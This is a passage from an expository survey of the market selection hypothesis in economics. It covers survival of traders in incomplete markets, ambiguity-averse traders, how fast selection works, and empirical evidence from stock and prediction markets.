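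Access to more markets can therefore ruin a trader. Guerdjikova and Quiggin give the example of an employer who replaces a guaranteed-benefit pension with one that lets workers choose their own investments. In the model, a trader who gains access to new bets vanishes unless their beliefs about the new events are at least as accurate as those of the people already betting on them. If one of those people knows the true probabilities, even a newcomer who learns by Bayes' rule vanishes, though perhaps very slowly. Guerdjikova and Quiggin suggest that this could justify some restrictions on investment. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) also examines this question.

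These results depend on traders signing all contracts at the start. Guerdjikova and Quiggin find that the main ideas still hold when people trade period by period, but that the rule for survival becomes much more complicated and generally depends on more than traders' beliefs, patience and restrictions.

### Survival without regard to accuracy

Beker and Chattopadhyay study two equally patient traders with bounded incomes who trade period by period in an incomplete market with one asset that always pays something. They first prove that if the market never becomes effectively complete, the two traders cannot both keep their consumption above some fixed positive level forever. Either one of them vanishes, or each one's consumption falls arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

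If two equally patient traders have the same beliefs and a complete market, the ratio of their marginal utilities never changes. When some bets are missing, trade makes them agree only on the value of the asset that exists, so the ratio rises after some events and falls after others. There is always some chance of an appreciable rise in the near future, so a run of rises eventually pushes the ratio above any given level. When the ratio is very high, one trader consumes almost nothing. Similarly, a run of falls eventually leaves the other trader consuming almost nothing.

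The theorem assumes that neither trader's probability for the actual history becomes negligible relative to the other's, so it covers traders who have the same beliefs, but not Ann and Bob. A second theorem, which does cover them, assumes that each trader's income depends only on the current event, that the next event depends only on the current one, and that debts stay within a fixed limit. Under these assumptions, for most distributions of income, a trader who always earns something does not vanish, whatever their beliefs or patience.

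Beker and Chattopadhyay show that some trader vanishes in a wide class of economies with incomplete markets, but that in many standard ones nobody does. Their main example shows that the accuracy of a trader's beliefs does not determine whether that trader vanishes.

In the example, both traders know the true probabilities and are equally patient. One has logarithmic utility, starts with some savings and earns nothing afterwards. The other earns income every period and has a different γ. The only asset pays an amount equal to the other trader's income. The logarithmic trader vanishes with probability one, and would still vanish if she were slightly more patient or if the other trader's beliefs were slightly wrong.

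Suppose the income is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the other trader has a γ of 2. Once the logarithmic trader is poor, the other trader consumes nearly all the income, so they value an extra unit after a high income only a quarter as much as after a low one. At those valuations, the logarithmic trader would like four times as much wealth after a high income as after a low one. The asset pays only twice as much, and no other bet is available. This costs her about 5.9 per cent of her wealth a period, so after 100 periods her consumption has typically fallen to 0.3 per cent of its earlier level. If she could make the missing bet, both traders would survive.

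Beker and Chattopadhyay conclude that no measure based only on the truth, the traders' beliefs and the available assets can predict who survives. In their example, a trader with correct beliefs, who would get the best possible score on any sensible measure of accuracy, eventually consumes nothing.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, start with a trader who survives and ask what that trader might believe. If there are fewer independent assets than possible events, several different beliefs would lead to the same trades. Suppose people can bet on whether tomorrow will be dry, but not on whether any bad weather will be rain or snow, and their incomes do not depend on the difference either. Someone who is right about the chance of a dry day can then be completely wrong about the chance of snow without losing anything. This kind of error persists,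 but it has no effect on prices.

Coury and Sciubba also construct cases in which errors affect prices. Suppose two people with logarithmic utility earn the same income, which is 1 in most periods and 0.5 in 4 per cent of them, and can trade only a bond. One knows the odds and has a discount factor of 0.95, and so values the bond at 0.95 × 1.04 = 0.988 when income is 1. The other has a discount factor of 0.90 but believes the chance of a low income is 9.8 per cent. This pessimism offsets the impatience, so the second person also values the bond at 0.988. When income is 0.5, both value the bond at half as much.

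The two therefore never trade, and both live on their incomes forever. In a complete market, the second person's impatience and inaccuracy would both reduce their chances of survival. If the second person corrected their belief, they would value the bond at only 0.936 in a good period and start to borrow, which would change the price. The example depends on an exact offset, and the slightest change in either belief would lead to trade. Beker and Chattopadhyay call a similar construction by Coury and Sciubba degenerate for this kind of reason. Still, the example shows that a trader's long survival in an incomplete market is poor evidence of accuracy.

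### The exception for logarithmic utility

Li (2022), in *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*, proves that the market selection hypothesis holds for traders with logarithmic utility in a market subject to sudden disasters, whether or not people can insure against the disasters.

The explanation has two parts. If their wealth consists entirely of things they can trade, people with logarithmic utility save the fraction β whatever they expect, so nobody gets ahead by saving too much. And an accurate trader with logarithmic utility follows the Kelly rule, here choosing the best of the portfolios on offer. Write R_A for the return on this portfolio and R_B for the return on anybody else's. After one period, the logarithm of A's wealth relative to B's changes on average by

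E[log R_A] − E[log R_B],

which cannot be negative, because A could have chosen B's portfolio. The argument doesn't require a complete set of bets. It requires only that both traders choose from the same set. It also holds at any prices, so it does not matter who sets them. If the two portfolios keep differing by more than a negligible amount, B's wealth relative to A's tends to zero.

Suppose a share gains 50 per cent with probability 0.4, stays the same with probability 0.3 and loses 40 per cent with probability 0.3, and the only alternative is cash. With two assets and three outcomes, the market is incomplete. The accurate trader puts 57 per cent of savings into the share. An optimist who believes the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 borrows to put in 121 per cent. The accurate trader's log return is higher by 0.032 a period on average, so if the two start with equal wealth, the accurate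 trader is typically about 25 times as rich after 100 periods. But in an incomplete market, inaccurate beliefs can reduce a trader's share of wealth only if they change what the trader buys. Someone who believes the probabilities are 0.2, 0.65 and 0.15 also puts in 57 per cent, and so keeps pace with the accurate trader as long as the share's possible returns stay the same.

The exception holds only if all its conditions do. The traders must save at the same rate. In Blume and Easley's example, an accurate trader with logarithmic utility and the same discount factor as the optimist would save 35.4 per cent of wealth against the optimist's 37.5, and would fall behind by 6 per cent a period. Every trader must also be able to sell all their future income. Because this condition failed, the pessimist with only a bond could over-save, and the accurate trader in Beker and Chattopadhyay's example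 could vanish. Finally, the traders need access to the same assets. In Suleyman Basak and Domenico Cuoco's 1998 model, which Kwon and Larsen extend, two equally patient traders have logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, but the one who cannot buy shares vanishes.

Where the conditions do hold, an inaccurate trader can still recover for a time. Another of Li's essays models an economy with a share, a bond and rare disasters that nobody can insure against. One trader updates beliefs in the standard way and the other is more pessimistic about disasters. The pessimist's relative wealth declines gradually in normal times and rises sharply after a disaster, because the other trader holds more of the share and loses more.

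## Traders who hold a range of probabilities

All the traders discussed so far have attached a single probability to each event, even if it was wrong. Many people are reluctant to do this. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if red has less than an even chance, black has more.

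Economists call this preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*, and have used it to explain why many people own no shares and why shares earn such high returns. Blume and Easley point out that these explanations usually assume that everybody in the market is ambiguity-averse. The explanations could fail if some traders are not ambiguity-averse and selection favours those traders.

### The maximin rule

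The best-known model of an ambiguity-averse trader comes from a 1989 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. The trader has a set of probabilities, calculates each option's lowest expected utility across that set, and chooses the option for which this minimum is highest.

Suppose Mia thinks the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each trade by its worst case. If a heads contract costs 0.45, she expects to lose 0.05 by buying it if the chance is 0.4, and 0.15 by selling it if the chance is 0.6, so she does neither. She buys only if the price is below 0.4 and sells only if it is above 0.6, whereas someone sure that the chance is 0.5 would bet at any price except 0.5. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang used this result in 1992 to explain why people stay out of the stock market. Anthropelos and Schneider (2022), in *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity*, compare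 the gap between the buying and selling prices to a dealer's bid–ask spread, and find that ambiguity-averse traders with sufficiently similar beliefs do not trade at all.

If Mia has logarithmic utility, she splits her money as if she believed whichever probability in her range is closest to the price. At a price of 0.35, she acts as if the chance of heads were 0.4. At 0.45, she puts 45 per cent of her money into heads and 55 per cent into tails, which buys equal numbers of the two contracts and leaves her with no risk.

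### When the total endowment is certain

Condie (2008), in *Living with ambiguity*, studied complete markets in which maximin traders trade with expected-utility traders who know the true probabilities. If the total endowment does not depend on chance, the maximin traders can survive, but they do not affect prices in the long run.

Suppose the coin is fair and Sam knows it, while Tom believes heads has a probability of 0.55. The price set by Sam and Tom is always between 0.5 and 0.55. This is inside Mia's range, so she buys a safe income and never bets. Sam gradually takes Tom's wealth, and Mia's share stays the same. The price is the average of Sam's and Tom's beliefs, weighted by their wealth, even if Mia owns 99 per cent of the total wealth.

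Total income is the same after heads as after tails, so everyone can have a safe income at once, and nobody has to persuade Mia to take a risk. *Ambiguity Aversion and Trade* (2011) shows more generally that if all traders follow the maximin rule and agree that the total endowment is unambiguous, no Pareto optimal allocation exposes anyone to ambiguity.

Mia is safe only if her range includes the true chance of heads. If that chance were 0.7 and Sam knew it, the price would approach 0.7 and Mia would sell heads contracts as if she were sure the chance was 0.6. She would then lose her wealth like any other inaccurate trader.

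### When somebody has to bear risk

Condie's other result is for an economy with *aggregate risk*, where the total endowment depends on chance. In such an economy, a maximin trader vanishes if there is also an accurate expected-utility trader and the true probabilities are strictly inside the maximin trader's range.

Suppose the traders together receive 1.25 units after heads and 1 unit after tails. For simplicity, suppose also that they have logarithmic utility, look one round ahead and reinvest everything. If Sam owns almost all the wealth, the heads contract costs 0.444 of the price of a certain payment and the tails contract costs 0.556. Tails costs more because an extra unit is worth more when the traders have less in total. Both prices are inside Mia's range, so she takes no risk. Sam puts half his money into each contract, which gives him more after heads than after tails. He earns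 a reward for bearing this risk, and his log wealth grows on average by 0.006 more per toss than Mia's. After 1,000 tosses, her wealth relative to his has typically fallen to 0.2 per cent of its starting value.

At these prices, an expected-utility trader would choose Mia's safe portfolio only if they believed heads had a probability of 0.444. Refusing to bet therefore has the same effect on Mia's wealth as holding that wrong belief.

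If Mia has more than about 45 per cent of the wealth, Sam cannot bear all the risk at prices she would refuse. The price of heads falls below 0.4, so she takes some of the risk. She then invests as if the probability of heads were exactly 0.4 and falls behind by 0.020 a toss. This argument requires the true probability to be strictly inside her range. If her range were 0.5 to 0.6, her worst case would be correct, and she would invest as Sam does.

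While Mia is rich, she raises the return on risky assets relative to safe ones, as economists had hoped ambiguity aversion would. A claim on the total endowment returns 3.5 per cent more on average than a safe asset when she owns almost everything, and 1.25 per cent more when Sam does. Blume and Easley conclude that maximin traders can explain high returns on shares only in the short run, or in a market where no expected-utility trader has correct beliefs.

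Mia's decline can be very slow, however, if she plans over an unlimited future. She then protects the value of that whole future, which one toss hardly affects. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the same coin and endowments, she acts as if heads had a probability of 0.497 once she is poor. Her consumption relative to Sam's would typically take over 400,000 tosses to fall to a thousandth of its starting value.

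### Caution that leads to saving

Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015), in *Survival with ambiguity*, use a different model and reach a different conclusion. In a 2012 version of the paper, they raise two objections to Condie's approach. The first is that Sam knows the true probability and Mia does not, so it is unclear whether she loses because she is ambiguity-averse or because she is less informed. The second is that the maximin rule is extreme, since it considers only the worst case.

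They use the *smooth* model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, in which a trader gives weights to several possible probability distributions. Suppose that before each toss somebody picks one of two coins at random, one with a 60 per cent chance of heads and the other with a 40 per cent chance, and does not reveal which. Everybody knows this procedure. An expected-utility trader simply treats each toss as fair. A smooth ambiguity-averse trader, Uma, calculates the expected value of her future under each coin and dislikes any difference between the two. Her utility today is

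V = u(c) + β φ⁻¹(Σ_n μ_n φ(E_n[V_next])),

where μ_n is the probability of coin n, E_n is the expectation if that coin is used, and φ is a function whose curvature measures her ambiguity aversion. If φ is a straight line, she is an ordinary expected-utility trader.

Suppose Uma's plans give her a future utility of 120 after heads and 80 after tails. The expected value is 104 with the better coin and 96 with the worse one. An expected-utility trader would value this future at 100. If φ is the logarithm, Uma values it at 99.92, and her caution changes her behaviour in two ways:

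- She gives the worse coin a weight of 0.52, so she bets as if heads had a probability of 0.496. This error costs her about 0.00003 a toss in log consumption relative to an accurate trader.
- She saves more, as if her discount factor were 0.08 per cent higher. This gains her about 0.0008 a toss.

The gain is 25 times the loss, so she outlasts an equally patient expected-utility trader whose beliefs are correct. Her extra saving resembles that of Olga, the optimist with recursive preferences, which are mathematically a special case of the smooth model.

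With φ(y) = −e^(−y/100) instead, Uma still values her future at 99.92 and still bets as if heads had a probability of 0.496, but she no longer saves extra, so her share of wealth shrinks toward zero. The earlier version of Uma takes over the market with almost identical bets.

Whether an ambiguity-averse trader survives depends on how φ changes as the trader becomes better off. *Absolute ambiguity aversion* is A = −φ″/φ′, and *prudence*, which governs how much ambiguity makes a person save, is P = −φ‴/φ″. Guerdjikova and Sciubba show that an ambiguity-averse trader survives against expected-utility traders with accurate beliefs if A falls as utility rises and P is at least 2A. If there is also aggregate risk, this trader drives them out. If A is constant or rising, the ambiguity-averse trader survives only when there is no aggregate risk.

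A rough calculation explains the factor of 2. Suppose the variance v of expected utility across the possible coins is small. Each period, the extra saving adds about ½v(PA − A²), and the distorted belief subtracts at most ½vA². The gain always covers the loss if P is at least 2A. The logarithm just meets this condition, with P equal to 2A, but the exponential function does not, because its P equals A. In the example, the loss is much smaller than its maximum because one toss gives little information about which coin was used.

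The result requires that the ambiguity never goes away. If somebody picked one coin at the start and used it forever, everybody would learn which it was, and Uma would survive without affecting prices in the long run. The result also requires that nobody can bet on which coin was picked, since Uma could otherwise insure herself. Under these conditions, the high reward for bearing risk can be permanent. The 2012 version proved only that traders such as Uma survive with positive probability. Beker's lecture on the published paper gives a stronger result: with probability one, they survive and the expected-utility traders vanish.

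### Penalties for unlikely probabilities

Under the maximin rule, Mia treats every probability in her range alike and ignores the rest. *On Asymptotic Behavior of Economies with Complete Markets* (da Silva, 2011) considers *variational preferences*, which let a trader find some probabilities more plausible than others. The trader looks for the probability that minimises expected utility plus a penalty, which is higher for less plausible probabilities. The maximin rule is the case where the penalty is zero inside the range and infinite outside it.

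In da Silva's example, a fair coin decides the total endowment, which is 1 + δ after heads and 1 after tails. Both traders have logarithmic utility, and one has accurate beliefs. The other considers a range of probabilities and judges a plan by whichever gives the lowest sum of expected utility and a penalty, where the penalty is ε times the probability's distance from one half. If this trader behaved exactly like the accurate one, they would consume 1 + δ times as much after heads as after tails, which adds log(1 + δ) to their utility. Shifting a probability of x from heads to tails would then lower expected utility by x log(1 + δ) but raise the penalty by xε. If ε is larger than log(1 + δ), the worst case is the true probability of one half, and the trader survives. When δ is 0.25, ε has to be above about 0.22.

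This trader is still ambiguity-averse, but would show caution only when facing larger risks. The trader survives by behaving as an accurate expected-utility trader would, and so has no separate effect on prices. If the penalty is instead zero for all probabilities close to the truth, the trader vanishes when there is aggregate risk, as Mia does.

da Silva also finds that of two traders who differ only in their ambiguity aversion, the less averse one survives whenever the more averse one does, under a technical condition. In Guerdjikova and Sciubba's model, by contrast, ambiguity aversion can be an advantage. The reason is that variational preferences distort a trader's probabilities but never make the trader act more patiently.

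*Survival and Uncertainty through Variational Preferences* (da Silva, 2015) examines traders whose penalty for each probability they consider depends on the relative entropy between it and a reference probability. Subject to a condition on their utility function, these traders survive if and only if forecasts based on the reference probability converge to the truth in Sandroni's demanding sense. In this model, the penalty grows over time relative to the utility at stake, so the traders' caution fades.

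*Ambiguity aversion in the long run* (Araujo, da Silva and Faro, 2016) studies a market where smooth ambiguity-averse traders can default on their debts but face a penalty for doing so. If the traders' average probabilities do not converge, the market has no equilibrium, because some traders would want to sell unlimited promises to pay in events they consider almost impossible. But the traders' views about ambiguity need not converge. One trader may think that two theories of the economy are equally likely while another is certain of a half-and-half mixture of them, and the two can still trade forever.

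### Whether selection favours a single probability

Selection acts on what traders buy and how much they save. A trader with a single probability could have made any one of Mia's choices, but that probability would have to change with the price. When she loses to Sam, it is because the probability implied by her trades is wrong and his is right. Tom has a single probability, yet he loses everything to Sam in the economy without aggregate risk, where Mia loses nothing.

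By not betting, she also protects Tom. If they are the only traders in that economy, the price stays at 0.55 forever, because it is inside her range and she never bets against him. A trader who was sure that the coin was fair would have taken his money and corrected the price.

With aggregate risk, whether Mia survives depends on the other traders. Suppose she and Tom are the only traders in the economy where traders look one round ahead and the total is 1.25 after heads. When Tom owns almost everything, the price of heads is 0.494, so Mia's safe portfolio is the one a trader with a nearly correct belief would choose, and she gains on him. When she owns almost everything, she acts as if heads had a probability of 0.4, and he gains on her. Both therefore survive, but Sam would drive out either of them.

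Even with Sam in the market, the width of the range matters. If Mia narrowed hers to between 0.49 and 0.51, she would fall behind him by only 0.0002 a toss, compared with 0.005 for Tom. So a trader with a narrow range around the true probability falls behind much more slowly than one with a single probability that is wrong by 0.05.

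## How long selection takes and what has been observed

The theorems describe how wealth is distributed as time goes to infinity. A trader whose beliefs are slightly wrong may lose wealth too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime, so whether selection matters in real markets depends on its speed.

### Half-lives

Suppose two traders are equally patient, have the same relative risk aversion γ and disagree only about how fast the economy grows on average. One is right, and the other's forecast is always off by e. If growth has a volatility of σ, a result in Majumdar implies that the logarithm of the mistaken trader's consumption, relative to the accurate trader's, falls on average by

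e²/(2γσ²)

per year. Dividing 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, by this rate gives a half-life, the time in which the ratio typically halves.

| Volatility | Error in growth forecast | Half-life if γ = 1 | Half-life if γ = 5 | Chance that the mistaken trader has gained ground after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 point | 12 years | 62 years | 12% |
| 3% | 0.5 points | 50 years | 250 years | 28% |
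| 15% | 3 points | 35 years | 173 years | 24% |
| 15% | 1 point | 312 years | 1,560 years | 41% |

Halving the error makes selection take four times as long. Risk aversion also slows selection, but it does not change the last column because it shrinks the average loss and the random swings in the same proportion.

Yan calibrated a model of this kind and called selection among traders with the same preferences "excessively slow". The last row of the table is consistent with this. Misjudging growth by a full percentage point every year is a large error, yet in a market as volatile as most stock markets, it takes three centuries to halve a trader's relative consumption, even with logarithmic utility.

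The accurate trader wins only as fast as evidence accumulates against the other trader's belief, which is slow when the belief is about an average. With an annual volatility of 15 per cent, the standard error of the average growth rate is still 2.1 percentage points after 50 years of data, so an error of 1 point is hard to detect. A careful trader could therefore also make the mistakes that last longest in such a market.

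Traders can bet on things other than growth, and if they disagree about many independent events, the rates of loss add up. Suppose the shares of 100 companies move independently, each with a volatility of 20 per cent, and a trader misjudges each one's expected return by 2 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If γ is 1, the half-life is 139 years when the trader bets on a single company and 1.4 years when the trader bets on all 100. If γ is 5, the half-life from betting on all 100 is about 7 years. Fedyk and Walden (2007) argue in *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces* that selection can be fast for this kind of reason.

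The arithmetic depends on the errors being separate. If the trader is wrong about all 100 companies because of one mistaken view of the economy, and the shares rise and fall together, the 100 bets amount to little more than one. The arithmetic also depends on the trader acting on each opinion. Someone who buys a fund that holds shares in every company loses nothing by being wrong about individual companies.

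Fast selection need not favour the accurate trader. Pohl, Schmedders and Wilms (2016), in *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Agents and Long-Run Risk*, model traders with recursive preferences who disagree about how long changes in the economy's growth rate last. Traders who expect these changes to fade quickly see less risk in shares, and they accumulate wealth on average even when they are wrong. In the baseline calibration, they start with a very small share of consumption, but within a century their share grows enough to lower the extra return on shares over safe assets by about 2 percentage points. With a slightly larger disagreement, the extra return falls by more than 3.5 points.

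### Newcomers

Traders in the theorems live forever. With a volatility of 3 per cent, an error of 1 percentage point and a γ of 5, fifty years of trading typically reduces the mistaken trader's consumption by 43 per cent relative to the accurate trader's. If the mistaken trader then dies and someone with new money and untested beliefs replaces them, much of the effect of selection is lost.

Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Doyne Farmer published a model of this in 2023. Each week an event either happens or does not, with a probability equal to the average of everybody's beliefs, so beliefs are self-fulfilling. People have logarithmic utility and bet with Arrow securities. They update their beliefs by giving a weight of about 2 per cent to the latest event and the rest to their previous belief. They live for 50 years on average, and a newborn with a random belief replaces each person who dies.

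The simple average of people's beliefs sets the probability of the event, while the wealth-weighted average sets the price. The two averages differ when wealth is unequal, so some people's beliefs are more accurate than the price and others' are less accurate, and money keeps moving between them. The disagreement never ends because newborns keep arriving and nobody's learning ever settles.

Bouchaud and Farmer simulated a million people and reported a realistic distribution of wealth, with a Gini coefficient of 0.70 (0 means everyone is equally rich, and a value close to 1 means one person owns everything). In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, a comment on the model, Toda (2026) traced this figure to a mistake. The program had averaged the wealth of each "dynasty" over 250 dates. A dynasty is a place in the population that successive people occupy,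 so rich and poor occupants partly cancelled out. At a single date, the same simulation has a Gini coefficient of 0.883, and the median person has 0.5 per cent of average wealth instead of the reported 39 per cent. Toda also rejects the claimed match to the distribution of very large fortunes, but accepts that learning and turnover can sustain disagreement and create great inequality.

The corrected figure makes the model harder to apply to real people. Wealth in the model includes the value of future income, which is the same for everyone, so the median person has pledged more than 99 per cent of their future income. Few lenders would accept such a promise. Much of the sorting also happens early in life. After three years, a person's first opinion makes up less than 5 per cent of their current belief, and Toda notes that differences in returns largely disappear within a few years of birth.

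The model does not show whether selection finds the truth, because no truth exists in it apart from what people think. It is relevant because a steady supply of newcomers can keep prices away from the true probability indefinitely. In a later review, Bouchaud (2026, *Non-Equilibrium Economics*) calls this and similar models plausible scenarios but says there is "no smoking gun" for them in the data.

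In Zhang's (2026) *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, mistaken traders survive in a model without births or deaths. Some traders are disciplined, and the rest follow emotion or rules of thumb. Disciplined traders grow faster when there are many mistakes to exploit. The others do better when disciplined traders are common, because disciplined traders supply liquidity (someone to trade with at a reasonable price) and keep prices sensible. In Zhang's numerical example, the disciplined group always ends up as 37.5 per cent of the market. Cheaper computing raises that share but removes the other group only if the cost advantage becomes large enough. If each group instead makes trading harder for the other, 37.5 per cent becomes a tipping point, and one group takes over.

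In Zhang's model, disciplined traders coexist with others because Zhang assumes that their advantage shrinks as they become more common. The model has no prices, so it gives no independent reason to expect this. In a complete market where traders have the same ordinary preferences, an accurate trader's advantage does not shrink in this way.

### Losses in stock markets

Losses alone prove little about selection. Fees can cause losses, and luck can delay them for a long time. Bob, for example, was ahead of Ann after 100 tosses in 18 per cent of cases. Evidence for selection would have to show that the losers' probabilities were less accurate than the prices they traded at, and that their influence on prices fell as a result.

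A 2000 study by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean followed the stock trading of 66,465 households with accounts at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4 per cent a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9 per cent. But before costs, frequent and infrequent traders earned about the same. The frequent traders' money went to brokers and dealers, not to people with better forecasts, so the study shows that frequent trading is costly, not that markets select for accurate beliefs.

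Barber and Odean's later work with Yi-Tsung Lee and Yu-Jane Liu comes closer, because it covers every trade in Taiwan from 1995 to 1999 and so includes the winners. Individual investors as a group lost 3.8 percentage points a year by trading, while institutions gained 1.5 points. Most of the individuals' loss went to commissions and taxes, but some went to better-performing traders. It is hard to tell from returns alone whether those traders had more accurate beliefs or traded on better terms.

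Regulators in several countries have also found that most retail accounts lose money when they trade with borrowed funds, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*. Borrowing magnifies the effect of stakes that are too large, so traders with accurate beliefs could lose this way too.

### Profits on prediction markets

Prediction markets are closer to the theory. On exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade Arrow securities that pay one dollar if a given event occurs, so the outcome eventually reveals what each contract was worth. Polymarket's records are also public. Selection depends on accurate traders being able to keep trading, and according to Finance Magnates, bookmakers often limit or ban customers who keep winning, whereas Polymarket does not.

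Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1 per cent of profitable users took 76.5 per cent of the profits. Three of them say in *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) that about 40 per cent of users are in profit. Successful users tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful users tend to accept existing offers. A user's results in one month only modestly predict the next month's, and Akey and colleagues warn that even this may reflect which users remain in the sample, not skill.

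Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck by comparing accounts' records with random trading. According to The Jerusalem Post, they studied 1.72 million accounts and about 13.8 billion dollars of trading from 2023 to 2025, and found that roughly 3 per cent of traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the right outcome. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that 44 per cent of the skilled traders were still skilled in data that the researchers had not used to identify them. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12 per cent of the most profitable accounts were among the skilled.

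This is the best evidence from real markets that some traders are persistently better informed and make money from it, but it does not establish that prices became accurate because wealth had moved to those traders. Skilled traders could set prices from their first day if they arrived with enough money. The low overlap between skill and profit also suggests that over three years, luck and bet size still largely determine who is rich. Copying the winners is therefore a poor strategy. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tested copying with simulated and real trades on Polymarket and concluded that past profits do not reliably lead to lasting advantages or to profits for the copier.

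A trader who can change an outcome can profit without being good at predicting it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers 16,073 five-minute Polymarket contracts on whether a price would go up or down, some of which traders had manipulated. Of 243,155 accounts, it classes 821 as manipulators because they took part in at least five manipulated contracts and made at least 2,000 dollars from them. Some of these accounts may just have been lucky, since the rule selects for profit.

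### Being right and making money

Joshua Della Vedova's 2026 study of 222 million prediction market trades seems at first to contradict the market selection hypothesis. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3 per cent of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9 per cent of the time and made 133 million dollars. Among human traders, accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the prices they got. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reprints the study's main results.

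However, picking the winning side is different from accuracy in the theorem, where a trader gains by giving the actual outcome a higher probability than the price implies. Someone who pays 85 cents for contracts that succeed 80 per cent of the time usually picks the winning side but loses 5 cents a contract on average, while someone who pays 50 cents for contracts that succeed 55 per cent of the time gains 5 cents. Casual traders in Della Vedova's data bought about three days before the outcome, when most of the news was already in the price, while automated traders bought more than eight days before. This timing accounted for about 70 per cent of the automated traders' advantage, and most of the rest came from getting better prices on each trade. The study therefore shows that money moved from slow traders to fast ones, but not whose probabilities were more accurate.

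Even when researchers have a forecaster's actual probabilities, the result depends on how they measure accuracy. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecaster's probability | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

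The forecaster is slightly better than the market by the sum of squared errors, a common measure, with 0.92 against 0.98. Yet a forecaster who bets by the Kelly rule loses 28 cents per dollar on average. The loss arises because the forecaster's relative entropy is higher than the market's, at 2.09 against 1.46. It is higher because the forecaster gave the most likely outcome a probability of only 0.04.

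Gu and colleagues prove that each standard measure of accuracy has a matching rule for sizing bets. The rule gives a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster beats the market by that measure, provided that the bets do not move the price too much. For squared error, the forecaster holds contracts in proportion to the gap between their own probability and the price. In the example, this means selling the first and third contracts and buying the second, which earns money on average because the first is so overpriced. Gu and colleagues also cite a public competition in which AI systems' forecasts became bets on prediction markets. Every system lost money, although several had forecast better than the market by standard measures. Losses are therefore weak evidence of inaccurate beliefs unless one also knows how the trader sized the bets.

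*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* tests whether betting on published forecasts of the 2024 American elections would have been profitable. A trader who believed the forecasts of Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight or *The Economist* would have lost between 92 and 100 cents per dollar on the national presidential race, and between 50 and 83 cents in the closest states. But a trader who believed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for the House of Representatives would have made 58 cents per dollar betting on individual districts at Kalshi's prices. The presidential losses are little evidence that the forecasts were less accurate than the market prices, because they come from a single national outcome and state results that tend to move together.

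### A mistake that has not disappeared

If selection removed inaccurate beliefs quickly, well-known errors would disappear from markets with many experienced traders. One such error is the favourite–longshot bias, in which bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests for this bias in the same 588 million trades, made by 2.48 million accounts, by calculating what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held the contract until the outcome.

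Contracts bought below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, and those bought at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. The loss is uncertain because its 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero, and it depends on a few heavily traded events. If each event counts equally, contracts bought below 10 cents gain 4.1 per cent. The bias is clear in politics and cryptocurrency and absent in sports.

Where traders lose money, they do so at every level of experience. People who overpay for longshots also come back. The tenth of accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots made 26.6 per cent of the next month's cheap purchases, and lost at about the same rate as other buyers.

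Longshot buyers lose too little to be driven out quickly. Someone who spends 1 per cent of their wealth a week on such contracts would lose about 10 per cent of it a year at the pooled rate, and many people can make that up from their salaries. In an incomplete market, a secure income protects longshot buyers in this way, so they can keep losing money to others without disappearing.

Limits on betting can produce the same bias even if everyone reasons well. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs in Prediction Markets*, study traders who start with different opinions, learn everything that prices reveal, and can each invest only a limited amount, as on the Iowa Electronic Markets, where the limit was 500 dollars. Suppose opinions about an event are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the price is 0.50. News arrives that is four times as likely if the event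 is going to happen than if it is not. Someone who thought the chance was 0.50 should now think it is 0.80, but the price rises only to 0.67. As the price rises, the optimists' limited money buys fewer contracts, so less optimistic people must also be willing to buy, and their beliefs set the price.

A fixed limit on stakes also blocks selection. It stops accurate traders from betting more as they win, so their influence on the price does not grow.

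### Accurate prices that need another explanation

Prediction markets often forecast well. Gómez-Cram's article for City AM, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, reports that one day before companies announced their earnings, Polymarket prices pointed to the right outcome 78 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for analysts' forecasts. Polymarket introduced these contracts only in September 2025, so wealth had little time to move between traders within them, although traders may have brought money they had won elsewhere.

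*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews research on how prices can become accurate faster than selection would make them. Many traders in election markets let their political preferences affect their bets, yet prices stay accurate because a smaller group of traders is ready to correct them. Attempts to push a price in the wrong direction can even make it more accurate by attracting informed traders. This process requires informed traders with enough money, but it doesn't require anyone else to be ruined. It fails where informed traders are scarce. On Manifold, a play-money site, researchers placed trades at random and found that they moved prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets with fewer traders.

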